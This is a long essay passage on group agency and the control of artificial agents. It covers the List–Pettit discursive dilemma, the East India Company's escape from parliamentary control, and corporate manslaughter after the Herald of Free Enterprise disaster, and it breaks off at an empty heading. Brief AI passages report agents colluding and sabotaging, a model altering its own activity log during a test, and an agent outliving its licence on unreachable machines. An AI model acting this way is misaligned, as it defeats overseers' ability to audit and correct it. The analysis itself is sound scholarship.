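An aggregation function *F* turns the members' sets into a single set for the group, *J* = *F*(*J*₁, …, *J*ₙ). Majority voting on each proposition is one such function. List and Pettit then set three conditions:

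| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible combination of complete, consistent and deductively closed views. | *F*(*J*₁, …, *J*ₙ) is defined for every such combination. |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which member holds which views. | *F*(*J*₁, …, *J*ₙ) = *F*(*J*σ(1), …, *J*σ(n)) for every reordering σ of the members. |
| Systematicity | The group's view on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. | There is one function *f* such that *p* is in *J* exactly when *f*(*d*₁(*p*), …, *d*ₙ(*p*)) = 1, where *d*ᵢ(*p*) is 1 if member *i* accepts *p* and 0 if not. |

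The theorem is that no *F* meets all three conditions and always gives the group a complete, consistent and deductively closed set of judgments.

The first table is enough to prove it for three judges. Two judges accept *P*, two accept *Q*, and two accept ¬(*P* ∧ *Q*). Anonymity and systematicity imply that only the number of supporters matters, so the court must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it must also accept *P* ∧ *Q*, which follows from the first two and contradicts the third. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept *P* ∧ *Q*, since it has not accepted the negation. But then it must also accept *P*, which it has not done. A similar pattern of votes exists for every larger odd number of members. If the number is even, equally many members can accept *P* ∧ *Q* and ¬(*P* ∧ *Q*), so the group must accept both or neither.

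Universal domain and anonymity are hard to object to in a court. Systematicity is more controversial, as List and Pettit acknowledge, because it prevents the judges from voting on the premises and then deriving the conclusion from the results. The theorem shows only that any rule of this kind will fail for some combination of members' views, not that groups are usually inconsistent.

### Ways out

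Groups do make consistent decisions, and List and Pettit's explanation is that these groups give up one of the conditions. A court that votes only on premises gives up systematicity. It votes separately on the contract and the breach, and its verdict on liability is whatever those two results imply. According to Moen, List and Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that such a group behaves like an agent guided by reasons.

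If the judges vote only on the conclusion, the defendant in the first table goes free, but the court may have trouble explaining why. To give consistent reasons, it has to deny either that there was a contract or that the defendant broke it, even though a majority believes each claim. The votes do not show which claim to deny, so the court needs another rule to choose.

A more general approach is to put the questions in a fixed order and let earlier answers limit later ones. The order can then determine the result. If the court first votes that there was a contract and then that the defendant is not liable, it has to conclude that the defendant did not break the contract. If it votes on the breach first and liability second, it has to conclude that there was no contract. List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about which questions come first, since one person may treat as a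 premise what another treats as a conclusion.

The members can also look at the inconsistent result, discuss it and vote again. Pettit has come to favour this method because no single order of priority suits every case. It works only if a member is willing to change their vote.

A more mechanical method is to choose the consistent set of answers that has the fewest disagreements with the members' individual answers. In the first table, each judge's own set has four disagreements in total, so the method produces a three-way tie. In the second table, the method never finds the defendant liable, because each judge's own set has fewer disagreements than the set that accepts every premise.

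Other solutions give up a different condition. A group can give one member the final say, which violates anonymity, or let that person decide only when the votes conflict. List and Pettit note that company directors often have this kind of authority, although shareholders may revolt. A group can also require a larger majority and accept that some questions will go unanswered. For *k* questions, requiring more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members to agree guarantees consistency. With three judges and three questions this means unanimity, so the court in the first table would not decide any of its questions.

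Finally, the judges' views may happen to allow them to sit in a row so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. If the number of judges is odd, the middle judge is then always in the majority, so majority voting produces that judge's views, which are consistent. Discussion may bring members closer to this pattern, but in *Group Agency* List and Pettit do not assume it will, even for panels of experts. They prefer to give up systematicity, partly because a group that relies on one person's judgment loses what its other members know.

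### What the theorem shows about groups

Two courts that vote on premises can reach different verdicts even when all six judges believe that the defendant is not liable. If the judges in one court vote as in the second table, that court finds the defendant liable. If all three judges in the other court reject every premise, that court does not. So a court's view on liability is not a function of its judges' views on liability, and Quinton's translation fails.

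Under the court's rule, its verdict still depends entirely on how the judges assess the three premises. If Judge A in the second table came to doubt that there was a valid contract, the court would reverse its verdict. As long as the rule stays the same, the group's attitudes as a whole supervene on its members' attitudes, so someone who knew the rule and every judge's views could work out everything the court would decide.

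Two groups whose members have the same opinions can reach different decisions if they use different rules to combine those opinions. List and Pettit take this as evidence that people need to understand a group as an agent rather than as a mere collection of individuals. The theorem alone doesn't seem to be enough to support that conclusion. A magazine's poll of critics can produce a ranking of films that no critic submitted, but nobody thinks the poll is an agent. A company is a better candidate because it also has goals and acts on its recorded views.

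### Do the members remain in control?

A sceptic can reply that people choose a group's procedure and can set it aside when they dislike the result. Moen makes a related point about groups that discuss an inconsistent result and vote again. List and Pettit describe these members as parts of a group mind reflecting on its own attitudes. Moen thinks they are individuals bargaining over what they want, and that their preferences explain the outcome without any group mind.

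However, people can choose a procedure without choosing each of its results. Those who decided that a court should vote on premises may have done so decades earlier, without foreseeing this case. Overriding the procedure can also be difficult. In the first table, the judges can avoid finding the defendant liable only by withdrawing a finding about the contract or the breach. Only Judge C disagrees with the first and only Judge B disagrees with the second, so there is no majority for withdrawing either finding. But the employees all oppose the pay sacrifice, so they could easily agree to ignore their procedure. The objection is strongest for small groups whose members agree about the result and can meet to change it, and weaker for a large company in which different committees settle the premises.

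Moen's complaint about strategic voting applies here too, because the dilemma arises only if members vote sincerely. He imagines a committee of three that will give a junior academic tenure if and only if the candidate is both a good researcher and a good teacher. The members' views follow the pattern in the first table:

1. Member A thinks the candidate is good at both. Member B thinks the candidate is a good researcher but a poor teacher, and Member C thinks the reverse.
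2. If everyone votes honestly on the premises, the candidate gets tenure, although B and C oppose it.
3. B and C know how the others will vote and care mainly about the outcome. B therefore votes that the candidate is a poor researcher as well, and C votes that the candidate is a poor teacher as well.
4. Both premises now lose by two votes to one, and the committee refuses tenure.

The committee would also have refused tenure if it had voted directly on the conclusion. Moen concludes that the members' preferences, not the group's procedure, determine the decision, so there is no reason to credit the committee with a mind of its own. He argues that, conversely, if members cared more about the reasons than the outcome, B and C would vote for tenure under a rule that puts the conclusion first. This argument is less convincing, because B would be helping the committee record that the candidate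 teaches well, which B thinks is false.

Changing the voting rule will not remove the problem. Dietrich and List, whose work Moen cites, extended the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about elections, to judgments on connected questions. They showed that if a rule always gives complete and consistent results and meets some modest further conditions, members can manipulate it unless it makes one of them a dictator.

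List and Pettit suggest choosing a rule that suits what the members care about, or changing what they care about. For example, colleagues might come to approve of honest votes and disapprove of strategic ones. Moen answers that under the first method, the members' preferences still control the group's decisions. He argues that the second works only if members know one another's real views, want one another's approval, and get it for voting honestly. He doubts that a majority who like the outcome of a strategic vote will disapprove of it.

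Moen does accept that if members preferred honesty, the group would control its own attitudes and we would have to treat it as an agent. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often people vote sincerely, which his examples cannot settle. Strategic voting also takes foresight. A party member who votes for tax cuts in January may not know that the party will support more defence spending in June, or that the two decisions will later count in favour of spending cuts the member opposes. Moen's argument seems stronger for a small committee that makes a single decision than for an organisation that builds up commitments over many years.

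The philosopher Kirk Ludwig is also sceptical, but for a different reason. In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), he argues that claims about what a corporation believes or does commit us to less than they seem to. A corporation's interests and goals persist while its staff come and go, which people often take as a sign that it has a mind of its own. Ludwig explains this persistence by the roles that staff fill. A role such as treasurer exists because people accept that whoever holds it has a certain function, and the holder performs that function partly through her own intentional acts.

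List and Pettit can agree that a court acts only when people in roles act, since they do not believe in any mysterious force above the members. They can add that no judge believes the verdict in the second table. A defender of Ludwig could answer that the judges, acting in their roles, have agreed to treat the defendant as liable, and that this is a joint action rather than a belief of the court. Whether the verdict counts as a belief then depends on what a belief is. On List's account, the court's recorded findings are good candidates for beliefs, since later orders and payments will be based on them.

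### Teams of AI agents

The theorem does not require the members to be human. Suppose three AI agents must decide whether to release a software update, and should release it only if it fixes a fault and creates no security hole. If their judgments follow the first table, a majority vote on every question will leave the team with the same contradiction as the judges. Copies of one model that have the same information may usually agree, which would make the problem rarer. But developers often use teams so that agents can work on different things, and those agents may reach different conclusions.

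The largest teams do not necessarily work by voting, however. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment with 1,000 agents running an early version of that model. The agents had to reproduce a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Anthropic had published such a proof in September 2026, after dozens of agents worked on it for 11 days under a researcher's direction. The new team finished in 28.7 hours without a researcher's direction, although it could build on 47 proved results from the earlier project.

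The team had one lead agent and 999 helpers. The experimenters gave it 60 statements to prove, including the final theorem, and told the lead to divide and assign the work. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record what they had finished. Each agent worked on a separate virtual machine without internet access, and a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran.

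In the theorem's terms, this team gave up anonymity, because the lead had a special role in deciding who did what. It also had little need to vote on whether a proof was correct, because software checked every step. A team deciding whether a product was safe, or whether a supplier had broken a contract, would often have no such check. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another like tools, with clear requests and responses, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as lasting peers without a clear hierarchy. The company's experiments also found collusion and sabotage among agents, so AI agents may not always vote sincerely.

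A team of AI agents might be a group agent, with attitudes that supervene on those of its members. The theorem would then help explain why the team's view on a question could differ from every member's view. The theorem would not be needed to separate the team's attitudes from those of the people who built it because, as List argues, an AI system's attitudes do not supervene on its makers' attitudes. People at Anthropic chose the statements for the Fermat team and assigned the lead and helper roles, but they gave the agents no further guidance on how to organise themselves and only a one-sentence sketch of how the proof might go.

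## The East India Company: a corporation that governed

The English East India Company began in 1600 as an association of London merchants who wanted to buy pepper and spices in Asia. Two centuries later it ruled most of India and had a larger army than Britain. People had made an artificial agent for one purpose, and it had acquired a kind of power that few of them had in mind. Parliament first seriously tried to regulate the Company's rule in 1773, but it did not transfer the government of India to the Crown until 1858.

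### A charter to trade and to govern

In 1600 merchants who wanted to form a corporation needed a charter, a document in which the monarch created the corporation and listed its powers. The *Charter of the East India Company*, granted by Elizabeth I, made the merchants "one body corporate and politick", with a monopoly of English trade beyond the Cape of Good Hope. According to *Founding of the English East India Company and early settlements*, the charter ran for 15 years, and the Crown could end it on two years' notice if it proved harmful to the state. A new charter made the Company a permanent body in 1609, according to the encyclopedia entry *English East India Company (EIC)*.

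Later charters added powers that now belong almost entirely to states. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, traces them using records from 16,740 meetings of the Company's directors and shareholders. From the start the Company could make laws and punish offenders, as long as its laws did not conflict with England's. In 1661 it gained the right to raise its own forces and to make peace with non-Christian rulers. The Crown handed it Bombay in 1669, and by 1677 it could mint coins. In the interview by Lewis and Runciman, Runciman observed that even the most powerful companies still lack two things, an army and a currency.

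The Company used its powers against English people too. In 1682 it had the Admiralty stop a ship on the Thames because the owner, Thomas Sandys, planned to trade in Asia without a licence. Sandys argued that the monopoly was void, and his side complained that the charter had set up "a sort of republic for the management of trade". The court found for the Company and held that its powers came from the king. But the court added that the Company had possessed the trade for nearly a hundred years and that possession "will in time give a right", so a power granted by the Crown was already beginning to resemble property.

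Historians disagree about when the Company became a government. In 1833 the politician Thomas Babington Macaulay found it "strange, very strange" that a society of traders should rule more people than the British government did at home. Stern (2011), who quotes him in *The Company-State*, is less surprised. He argues that the Company was a political body well before its conquests, since it already collected taxes, looked after public health, founded colonies and made war. Dalrymple (2019), in *The Anarchy*, puts the change in 1765, when he thinks the Company stopped resembling an ordinary trading corporation.

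These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Stern mainly describes the Company's powers and ambitions, while Dalrymple describes its strength. As early as 1689 the directors wrote to Bombay that revenue must "make us a nation in India". The Company then had a government's legal powers, but only a few ports in which to use them. If Stern is right, people who grant powers to an artificial agent should worry about what those powers allow, even if the agent has so far been too weak to do much with them.

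### Plassey and the revenue of Bengal

The Company had a fortified trading post at Calcutta in Bengal, the richest province of the Mughal Empire. The province's ruler, the nawab Siraj ud-Daula, attacked the post in 1756. Robert Clive, who had joined the Company as an accountant, recaptured Calcutta and defeated the nawab at Plassey in June 1757. Dalrymple thinks the victory owed as much to bribes and forged contracts as to fighting. The Company's men sent the contents of the Bengal treasury down to Calcutta on a hundred boats. Clive passed £2.5 million to the Company and returned to Britain with a fortune of £234,000.

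The Company then defeated the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam, and in August 1765 he granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The transfer took place in Clive's tent, and the Mughal historian Ghulam Hussain Khan complained that it took less time than the sale of a donkey. From then on the Company could use Indian taxes to pay for soldiers and Indian goods.

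Estimates of the Company's power vary widely. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that it had 20 million subjects, an income of between £5 million and £6 million a year and an army of 50,000. He was boasting. Srivastava also cites a figure of 10 million for the Bengalis whom the Company began to tax in 1765, which would still have been twice the population of England. Dalrymple counts 250 clerks backed by 20,000 Indian soldiers in 1765, and nearly 200,000 troops in 1803, about twice the size of the British army. A lower estimate for 1805 is just over 150,000 troops, also larger than Britain's army.

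Famine struck Bengal in 1769 and lasted into 1770. Nobody counted the dead, but Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, reported that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. Writers often put the toll at 10 million, which is a third of an assumed population of about 30 million. If the population was 20 million, as Clive said, a third would be under 7 million, and if it was 10 million, a third would be a little over 3 million. Some historians now argue for a toll closer to 1 million.

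The Company did not cause the drought behind the famine, but it had little reason to care about the province's future. Dalrymple calls its rule the pillage of Bengal. He says high taxes further ruined the province after the famine, and collectors committed what people would now call major human rights violations. He also says the Company's men forced weavers to work "like so many slaves".

### Servants who traded for themselves

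The directors in London often could not make their employees obey them. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, using "agent" to mean someone who acts on another's behalf. The principal wants a job done, but the agent has other interests and knows more about local conditions.

Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, studied this problem by reconstructing the routes of 4,572 voyages from logs, letters and ledgers. The directors wanted captains to sail to Asia, load the goods waiting for them and come home. Many captains instead stayed for months, trading between Asian ports for their own profit on ships the Company was paying for. London was six to eight months away, so years could pass before the directors punished anyone. The ships' officers also carried the letters that told the directors about the trade.

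The Company tried making its employees swear oaths and put up bonds, money they would lose if they broke the rules. Edward Barlow, first mate on a voyage in 1682, complained about both and wrote that people's own consciences could judge how well they had kept the oath. He later became a captain and traded privately himself. The directors made some concessions to private trade, allowing officers space for their own cargo and, from 1680, leaving trade between Asian ports to individuals. But the Company leased its ships and had to pay the owners for delays, so the directors offered captains gratuities for returning on time.

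Erikson and Bearman conclude that the captains' disobedience helped the Company in the long run. By sailing where they liked, they connected markets that had been largely separate. The rival Dutch company kept tighter control through a headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta, but officials there concentrated on their existing income and failed to take up direct trade with China. Ruef (2015), in *Review of Between Monopoly and Free Trade*, reports a later estimate from Erikson's 2014 book that formal orders determined less than a fifth of the ports ships visited, while news from other crews determined nearly half. Ruef points out that orders often let a captain choose among the ports of a region, but Erikson treated them as orders to visit the largest English trading post there. Captains may therefore have been more obedient than her figure suggests.

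Policies that were good for trade were not necessarily good for the people of Bengal. After 1765 the directors had to supervise tax collectors and generals from the same distance. Letters to India and back took ten months, and Srivastava notes that a major war could begin and end in that time. The directors told Hastings, by then governor-general, not to interfere in disputes between the "Country Powers", meaning the Indian states. In 1784 he justified interfering in a conflict in Delhi by arguing that the phrase did not cover the emperor, Shah Alam. He wrote that a country power had to be permanent, and that the emperor's power was more like a "splendid bubble". This let him claim that he had followed the wording of the order while ignoring its purpose.

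### How Parliament gained control

The state's oldest means of controlling the Company was the charter, which the state could alter, renew or refuse to renew. In the 1690s a rival company obtained rights to the same trade, but the old company knew the business better and forced a merger, which was completed in 1709. Because the Company needed political favour, it also had a reason to buy it. According to Dalrymple, investigators found in 1693 that the Company had been paying £1,200 a year to prominent members of Parliament (MPs) and ministers, and its governor went to prison. But the Company kept its influence, and when Parliament later considered whether the revenue of Bengal belonged to the Crown, nearly a quarter of MPs held Company stock.

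The Company argued successfully that the *diwani* was its own legal property. The claim was plausible because the Mughal emperor had granted it, and a state cannot easily revoke a power that it did not grant. In 1767 the government settled for a payment of £400,000 a year.

Parliament got a better opportunity when the Company ran out of money. By 1772 it had debts of £1.5 million and owed another £1 million in tax. The prime minister, Lord North, had its accounts audited and offered a rescue on conditions, which became the Regulating Act of 1773. The Act created the post of governor-general, which went to Hastings, and made the directors show ministers their correspondence from India. North did not press the question of who owned Bengal, and he left the Company's monopoly alone because it was the main channel through which Indian wealth reached Britain. The Act established that Parliament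 could set terms for the Company's government in India, but it did not give ministers control over the governor-general. In 1782 Parliament called on the directors to remove Hastings for unlawfully imprisoning the raja of Benares. They agreed in August but changed their minds in October, after Hastings had gained ground in a war against the Maratha states.

The India Act of 1784 went further by setting up a Board of Control, whose government-appointed commissioners could inspect and change the directors' orders on war, revenue and administration. The Company kept its trade. The Act also forbade it to pursue "schemes of conquest and extension of dominion", but this part failed. By 1803 the Company had captured Delhi and controlled almost all of the subcontinent. Richard Wellesley, the governor-general behind much of this expansion, despised the Company's commercial spirit and, according to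 Dalrymple, answered to his friend Henry Dundas, the minister in charge of the Board. The Act therefore made the Company more obedient to the British government but no less dangerous to its neighbours.

Parliament also tried to hold an individual, Hastings, to account. In 1786 the MP Edmund Burke, a former defender of the Company's charter, began proceedings to impeach him, and the House of Lords tried him from 1788 to 1795. Burke read out a statement in which Hastings claimed that the Company's sovereignty over Benares rested on the law of the Mughal Empire and not on any Act of Parliament. Burke replied that the Company was a "subordinate sovereign power", which ruled its subjects but remained answerable to the state that had entrusted it with power. The Lords acquitted Hastings.

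Srivastava argues that the conquest of Bengal led the Company's leaders to regard their power as theirs by right and no longer as a loan. Part of her evidence is that the directors defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" in 1698 but spoke only of rights in the 1770s. This evidence seems thin, because they were pleading their "rights and privileges" again in 1783. The statement that Burke read out supports her view much better.

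Burke may also have chosen the wrong man. Dalrymple writes that Hastings had fought against the looting of Bengal when he was young, and that his enemy Philip Francis was wrong to blame him for all the corruption there. Dalrymple still judges, in a passage Srivastava quotes, that the trial publicized the Company's violence and prepared the way for more regulation. His book begins with a remark by Lord Thurlow, the Lord Chancellor during the impeachment, that corporations have "neither bodies to be punished, nor souls to be condemned". The impeachment avoided this problem by trying a person, but once Hastings was acquitted there was nobody left to punish.

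Parliament next used charter renewals to take away the Company's business. It ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and with China in 1833, when the Company stopped trading altogether. The Company now had no commercial profits to put ahead of its duties as a government, but it still had shareholders, and the 1833 settlement required their dividends to be paid from the revenues of India. After a major rebellion in 1857, Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown, and in 1874 it dissolved what was left of the Company.

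Parliament transferred the Company's rule to the Crown 93 years after the grant of the *diwani*. Bengalis suffered taxation and famine because of the delay, and people elsewhere in India suffered wars of conquest. The transfer did not make India's rulers answerable to Indians, who had no vote in Parliament. There is therefore only some truth in the long-standing view, mentioned in the Dublin Review of Books' *A Licence to Print Money*, that the will of England, expressed through Parliament, eventually curbed the Company's abuses.

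### The Company's own people as a limit

The members who enriched themselves at Bengal's expense could also obstruct the Company. Francis sat on Hastings's council, fought a duel with him and took accusations against him back to London, where they led to the impeachment. Francis's motives were partly selfish, since he hoped to become governor-general himself, but he knew things an outsider could not have known. Burke built his case using the Company's own records, which he requested repeatedly.

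Soldiers were a much greater threat. The Company had few Europeans in India and relied on Indian soldiers, known as sepoys, for most of its force. Its European officers gained influence by presenting themselves as the only people who could keep the sepoys loyal. But in 1809 more than 90 per cent of the white officers in the Company's southern territories themselves mutinied in an attempt to overthrow the governor. In 1857 sepoy regiments in northern India rebelled, and the rebellion spread well beyond the army. British forces put it down with great bloodshed, but it ended the Company's rule.

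The Company's need for human cooperation limited what it could do, but it could do great harm before reaching that limit, and people died in large numbers. It would be too generous to call this a moral check. The officers of 1809 were pursuing their own interests, and most employees went along with a system that paid them well. The sepoys had helped the Company conquer India for a century before the northern regiments rebelled.

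### Controls that do not need human officers

Several of the controls on the Company worked only because its officers were human. Oaths relied on their consciences, and bonds and gratuities relied on their desire for money. Recall threatened their careers, and impeachment threatened their fortunes and reputations even if they were acquitted. British critics also shamed men who came home rich from India by calling them "nabobs", a corruption of the title of nawab. None of these methods would obviously work on an AI agent, although a bond or a trial could still influence the people who deploy one.

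A charter with a fixed term, by contrast, lapses unless somebody renews it, no matter who or what runs the company. Audits, conditional loans, the withdrawal of a monopoly and dissolution also apply regardless of the manager. Parliament ended the Company's monopolies without having to frighten or persuade any particular officer. A legislature could impose similar terms on a company managed by an AI agent.

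These controls still depend on people outside the agent, and sometimes on people inside it. Ending a charter works because courts stop upholding the company's rights, banks stop lending to it and its staff stop taking its orders. In 1858 Parliament took over the Company's working government largely by changing whom its officials and soldiers served. An AI agent has no such staff to transfer. If it ran on machines that the authorities could not reach, it could keep operating after its legal permission expired.

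An audit also needs reliable records. After the 1784 Act the directors told Hastings that they found it difficult, and often impossible, to discover what posts in India were worth, so they left him to decide which ones to cut. Overseers of an AI agent could have a complete log of its actions within seconds, instead of waiting ten months for an exchange of letters. But they would have to prevent the agent from altering the log, as Mythos 5 altered the record of its earlier activity during its cybersecurity test. They would also have to read the log quickly. The directors' letters were too slow for a war, and a human review that takes a day may be too slow for an agent that can act many times a minute.

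Even a control that works on any kind of agent is useless if nobody is willing to apply it. Parliament could have refused to extend the Company's rule in 1793, 1813 or 1833, but extended it each time. By then the Company was running a large part of the British Empire, and ending its rule would have meant finding a replacement.

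## The Herald of Free Enterprise: blaming a company when no individual is to blame

On the evening of 6 March 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Water poured in, and the ship capsized within about two minutes. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015) puts the death toll at 193. An official inquiry condemned the company that ran the ferry, but in 1990 the company and all seven people charged alongside it were acquitted of manslaughter. Some two centuries earlier, Lord Thurlow had complained that corporations have no bodies to punish and no souls to condemn, and English criminal law still had no good way to deal with this problem.

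### How the ferry came to sail with its doors open

The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer should have made sure they were shut, but he went to the bridge too early. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and had no warning light for them. The company's standing orders required him to assume the ship was ready for sea unless someone reported a problem, so he sailed when nobody did.

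The judge Barry Sheen led the inquiry, which reported in September 1987. He criticised all three men but also found serious faults among the managers ashore. Another of the company's ferries had already sailed with its doors open, and captains had asked for warning lights on the bridge. Managers treated the request as a joke. One asked whether the captains also needed a light to tell them if the man at the doors was awake and sober. Sheen concluded, in a line that List quotes, that a "disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom.

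None of these failures seems to match the scale of the disaster. A sailor who oversleeps and a manager who writes a sarcastic memo have both done something wrong, but few people would say that either had killed 193 people.

### Why the manslaughter case failed

The Director of Public Prosecutions at first decided against manslaughter charges. After an inquest jury found that the victims had been unlawfully killed, he ordered a police investigation, and in June 1989 prosecutors charged seven people, from the assistant bosun up to directors. They also charged the company, which had a new owner and was now called P&O European Ferries.

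The company tried to stop the case before it began. According to the report of the ruling in *P&O European Ferries (Dover) Ltd*, it accepted that a corporation could have a criminal state of mind but argued that only a natural person could commit manslaughter. The judge, Sir Michael Turner, rejected this argument and held that a company could be guilty of manslaughter if someone who acted as its "controlling mind" did everything the crime required.

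This was a victory for the prosecution in principle, but it made the case against the company depend on the case against its senior people. The charges alleged an "obvious" risk that the ferry would sail with its doors open and capsize. The Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* reports that Turner stopped the trial after 27 days because the risk had not been obvious to any of the defendants until the disaster. He told the jury to acquit the company and five of the individuals. The prosecution then dropped its case against the other two, the chief officer and the assistant bosun, who were too junior to count as the company's controlling mind anyway.

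The captain's lawyer said that his client had relied on procedures that had proved safe on 60,000 crossings. That may explain why an individual captain did not see the danger. But the company had received reports from many captains, and its files contained better evidence of the risk than any one captain was likely to have.

The same problem arose after a train crash at Southall, in west London, in September 1997. A high-speed train passed two warning signals and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The train had two devices that could have prevented this, but both were switched off, and there was no second driver in the cab. The train company admitted a health and safety offence, and the judge fined it £1.5 million for "a serious fault of senior management". But he would not let a jury consider manslaughter, because the prosecution had not identified a senior person who was guilty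 of it.

The Court of Appeal's *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000) confirmed that he was right about the law. The court quoted Lord Reid, an earlier judge, who said that a corporation has no mind or hands and must act through living people. When a sufficiently senior person acts for it, "his mind is the mind of the company". Lawyers call this rule the identification doctrine. The prosecution had suggested adding together several managers' minor failures until they amounted to gross negligence by the company. The court rejected this too, and said that any change was a matter for Parliament.

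The doctrine made small companies much easier to convict than large ones. If a builder owns and runs a firm and personally sends a worker into an unsafe trench, his guilt counts as the firm's. In a large company, one department may know about a danger while another has the power to remove it, and perhaps nobody in either is grossly negligent. Lord Reid's rule does not allow for the possibility, central to List and Pettit's theory, that a group's attitudes depend on those of many members without matching any one member's.

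### Corporate manslaughter since 2007

Parliament changed the law with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which came into force in April 2008. An organisation now commits the offence if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. Senior management's part must be a substantial element of the breach, but no senior manager has to be personally guilty of manslaughter. The jury may also consider whether "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" in the organisation encouraged the failure, and Sheen's findings about the ferry company would be relevant evidence of this.

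In the Act's first fifteen years, courts convicted perhaps only a few dozen organisations, most of them small or medium-sized firms. The first was Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, fined £385,000 in 2011 after a trench collapsed and killed a young geologist. Most later fines have also been in the hundreds of thousands of pounds, although the sentencing guideline introduced in 2016 allows up to £20 million for a large organisation.

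Proving gross negligence is also difficult. In January 2016 a judge ended the trial of an anaesthetist and a hospital trust over the death of a woman after a caesarean. His decision, *R v. Cornish and Maidstone Tunbridge Wells Ruling 2016* (2016), describes the test for gross negligence manslaughter as "a very high hurdle" for the prosecution. The Act removed one obstacle to prosecution that had protected P&O, but prosecutors still have to show that an organisation's conduct was extremely bad.

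Parliament has since relaxed the identification doctrine for other crimes. HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* explains that from December 2023 a company could be guilty of an economic crime such as fraud if a senior manager committed it. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this to every offence from 29 June 2026. Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that a senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or deciding how to manage them. The manager must have been acting within their actual or apparent authority, and the organisation cannot defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the crime.

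The new rule covers people lower in the hierarchy than Lord Reid's did, but prosecutors still need a guilty individual, so it would not have helped them in the ferry case, where the court acquitted everyone. The 2007 Act departs much further from the old doctrine because it lets a jury judge how a company was organised.

### Can a company deserve blame?

Pettit discussed the ferry in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), where he argued that when people act through an organisation, the blame that individuals can fairly bear may be too small for the harm. This shortfall is a responsibility gap. List adopts the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition, in which a gap exists when something that people do not treat as responsible performs an act, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal person who had done the same thing would have been. For example, if one man had owned the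 ferry, laughed at repeated warnings and sailed with the doors open, most people would have blamed him for the deaths.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, think the idea of a shortfall is confused, because a bad event does not create a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody must carry. This is a good point, but List agrees with much of it. He imagines an unforeseeable stampede in a town centre, in which the pedestrians, the police and the council all behaved properly. People are hurt and nobody is to blame. So even if individuals bear too little blame, it does not follow that a company must bear the rest. Hein Duijf, in correspondence with List, pointed out that one could also conclude that we judge individuals too leniently. That is a serious option in the ferry case, since managers had ignored warnings.

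List therefore needs to show that a company is the right kind of thing to blame. He and Pettit call this fitness to be held responsible, and List gives three conditions for it:

- Moral agency: the agent can judge its options as right or wrong, and can act on those judgments.
- Knowledge: the agent has the information it needs to make such judgments, or could reasonably get it.
- Control: the agent can choose between its options.

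A dog can pursue a goal but does not meet the condition of moral agency. Someone whose captors keep all news from her may not meet the condition of knowledge.

A company can meet these conditions through its procedures. It may have an ethics committee that can forbid a profitable project and a compliance department that makes sure it stops. It can usually find out about the effects of its actions at least as well as an individual can. It has control if its board could have chosen a safer plan and its action resulted from its own decisions. It would not control an employee's act of sabotage, much as a person does not control a muscle spasm.

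The ferry company seems to have met two of the conditions. It knew about the danger because its captains had reported it, and it could have fitted the warning lights, since it did so on its other ships within days of the disaster. It is less clear that the company was a moral agent, because captains could complain but no procedure ensured that anyone would consider their complaints seriously.

If a company must have good procedures before we can blame it, a thoroughly careless company may escape blame because it is careless. In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit answer that it can make sense to hold a group responsible before it fully meets the conditions for responsibility, much as parents treat a teenager as responsible in the hope that she will become so. That is a reason to punish the company, but it does not quite show that the company deserves punishment.

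### Three ways for individuals to share the blame

Blaming a company does not excuse the people in it. List thinks that individuals can share responsibility for what a group does if they knowingly and willingly played one of three roles:

| Role | In a company | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Enacting | a manager or official who carries out the act | an operator who runs the system |
| Authorising | a director, shareholder or regulator | an owner, provider or regulator |
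| Designing | a founder or someone who wrote the rules | a manufacturer, programmer or policy maker |

On the *Herald*, the captain enacted the decision to sail, the directors authorised the service, and whoever wrote the standing orders designed a system that treated silence as a sign that all was well. Each could bear some blame, but according to List, there is no reason to expect their shares to add up to the blame the company deserves.

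It can also be hard to work out an individual's share of the blame. Suppose a board of seven votes by six to one to run a dangerous service. None of the six could prevent it by changing their vote alone, so if people are responsible only for the difference they make, none of the six is responsible. List prefers a test that lawyers use for causes, under which a vote contributes if it is a necessary part of some group of votes that is enough to pass the motion. Any four votes in favour are enough, and each of the six votes is needed in some group of four, so all six directors contributed. This seems right, since a director should not escape blame because five colleagues were just as reckless.

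Pettit also worries that if companies could not be blamed at all, people might form one to do something harmful while each of them had an excuse. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that anyone who forms a company for this purpose is already to blame for doing so. They are right about deliberate schemes, but the ferry company's managers probably did not have one. If managers are excused when they fail to see a danger, they have a reason not to look for dangers, even if nobody planned it that way.

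### A licence for powerful agents

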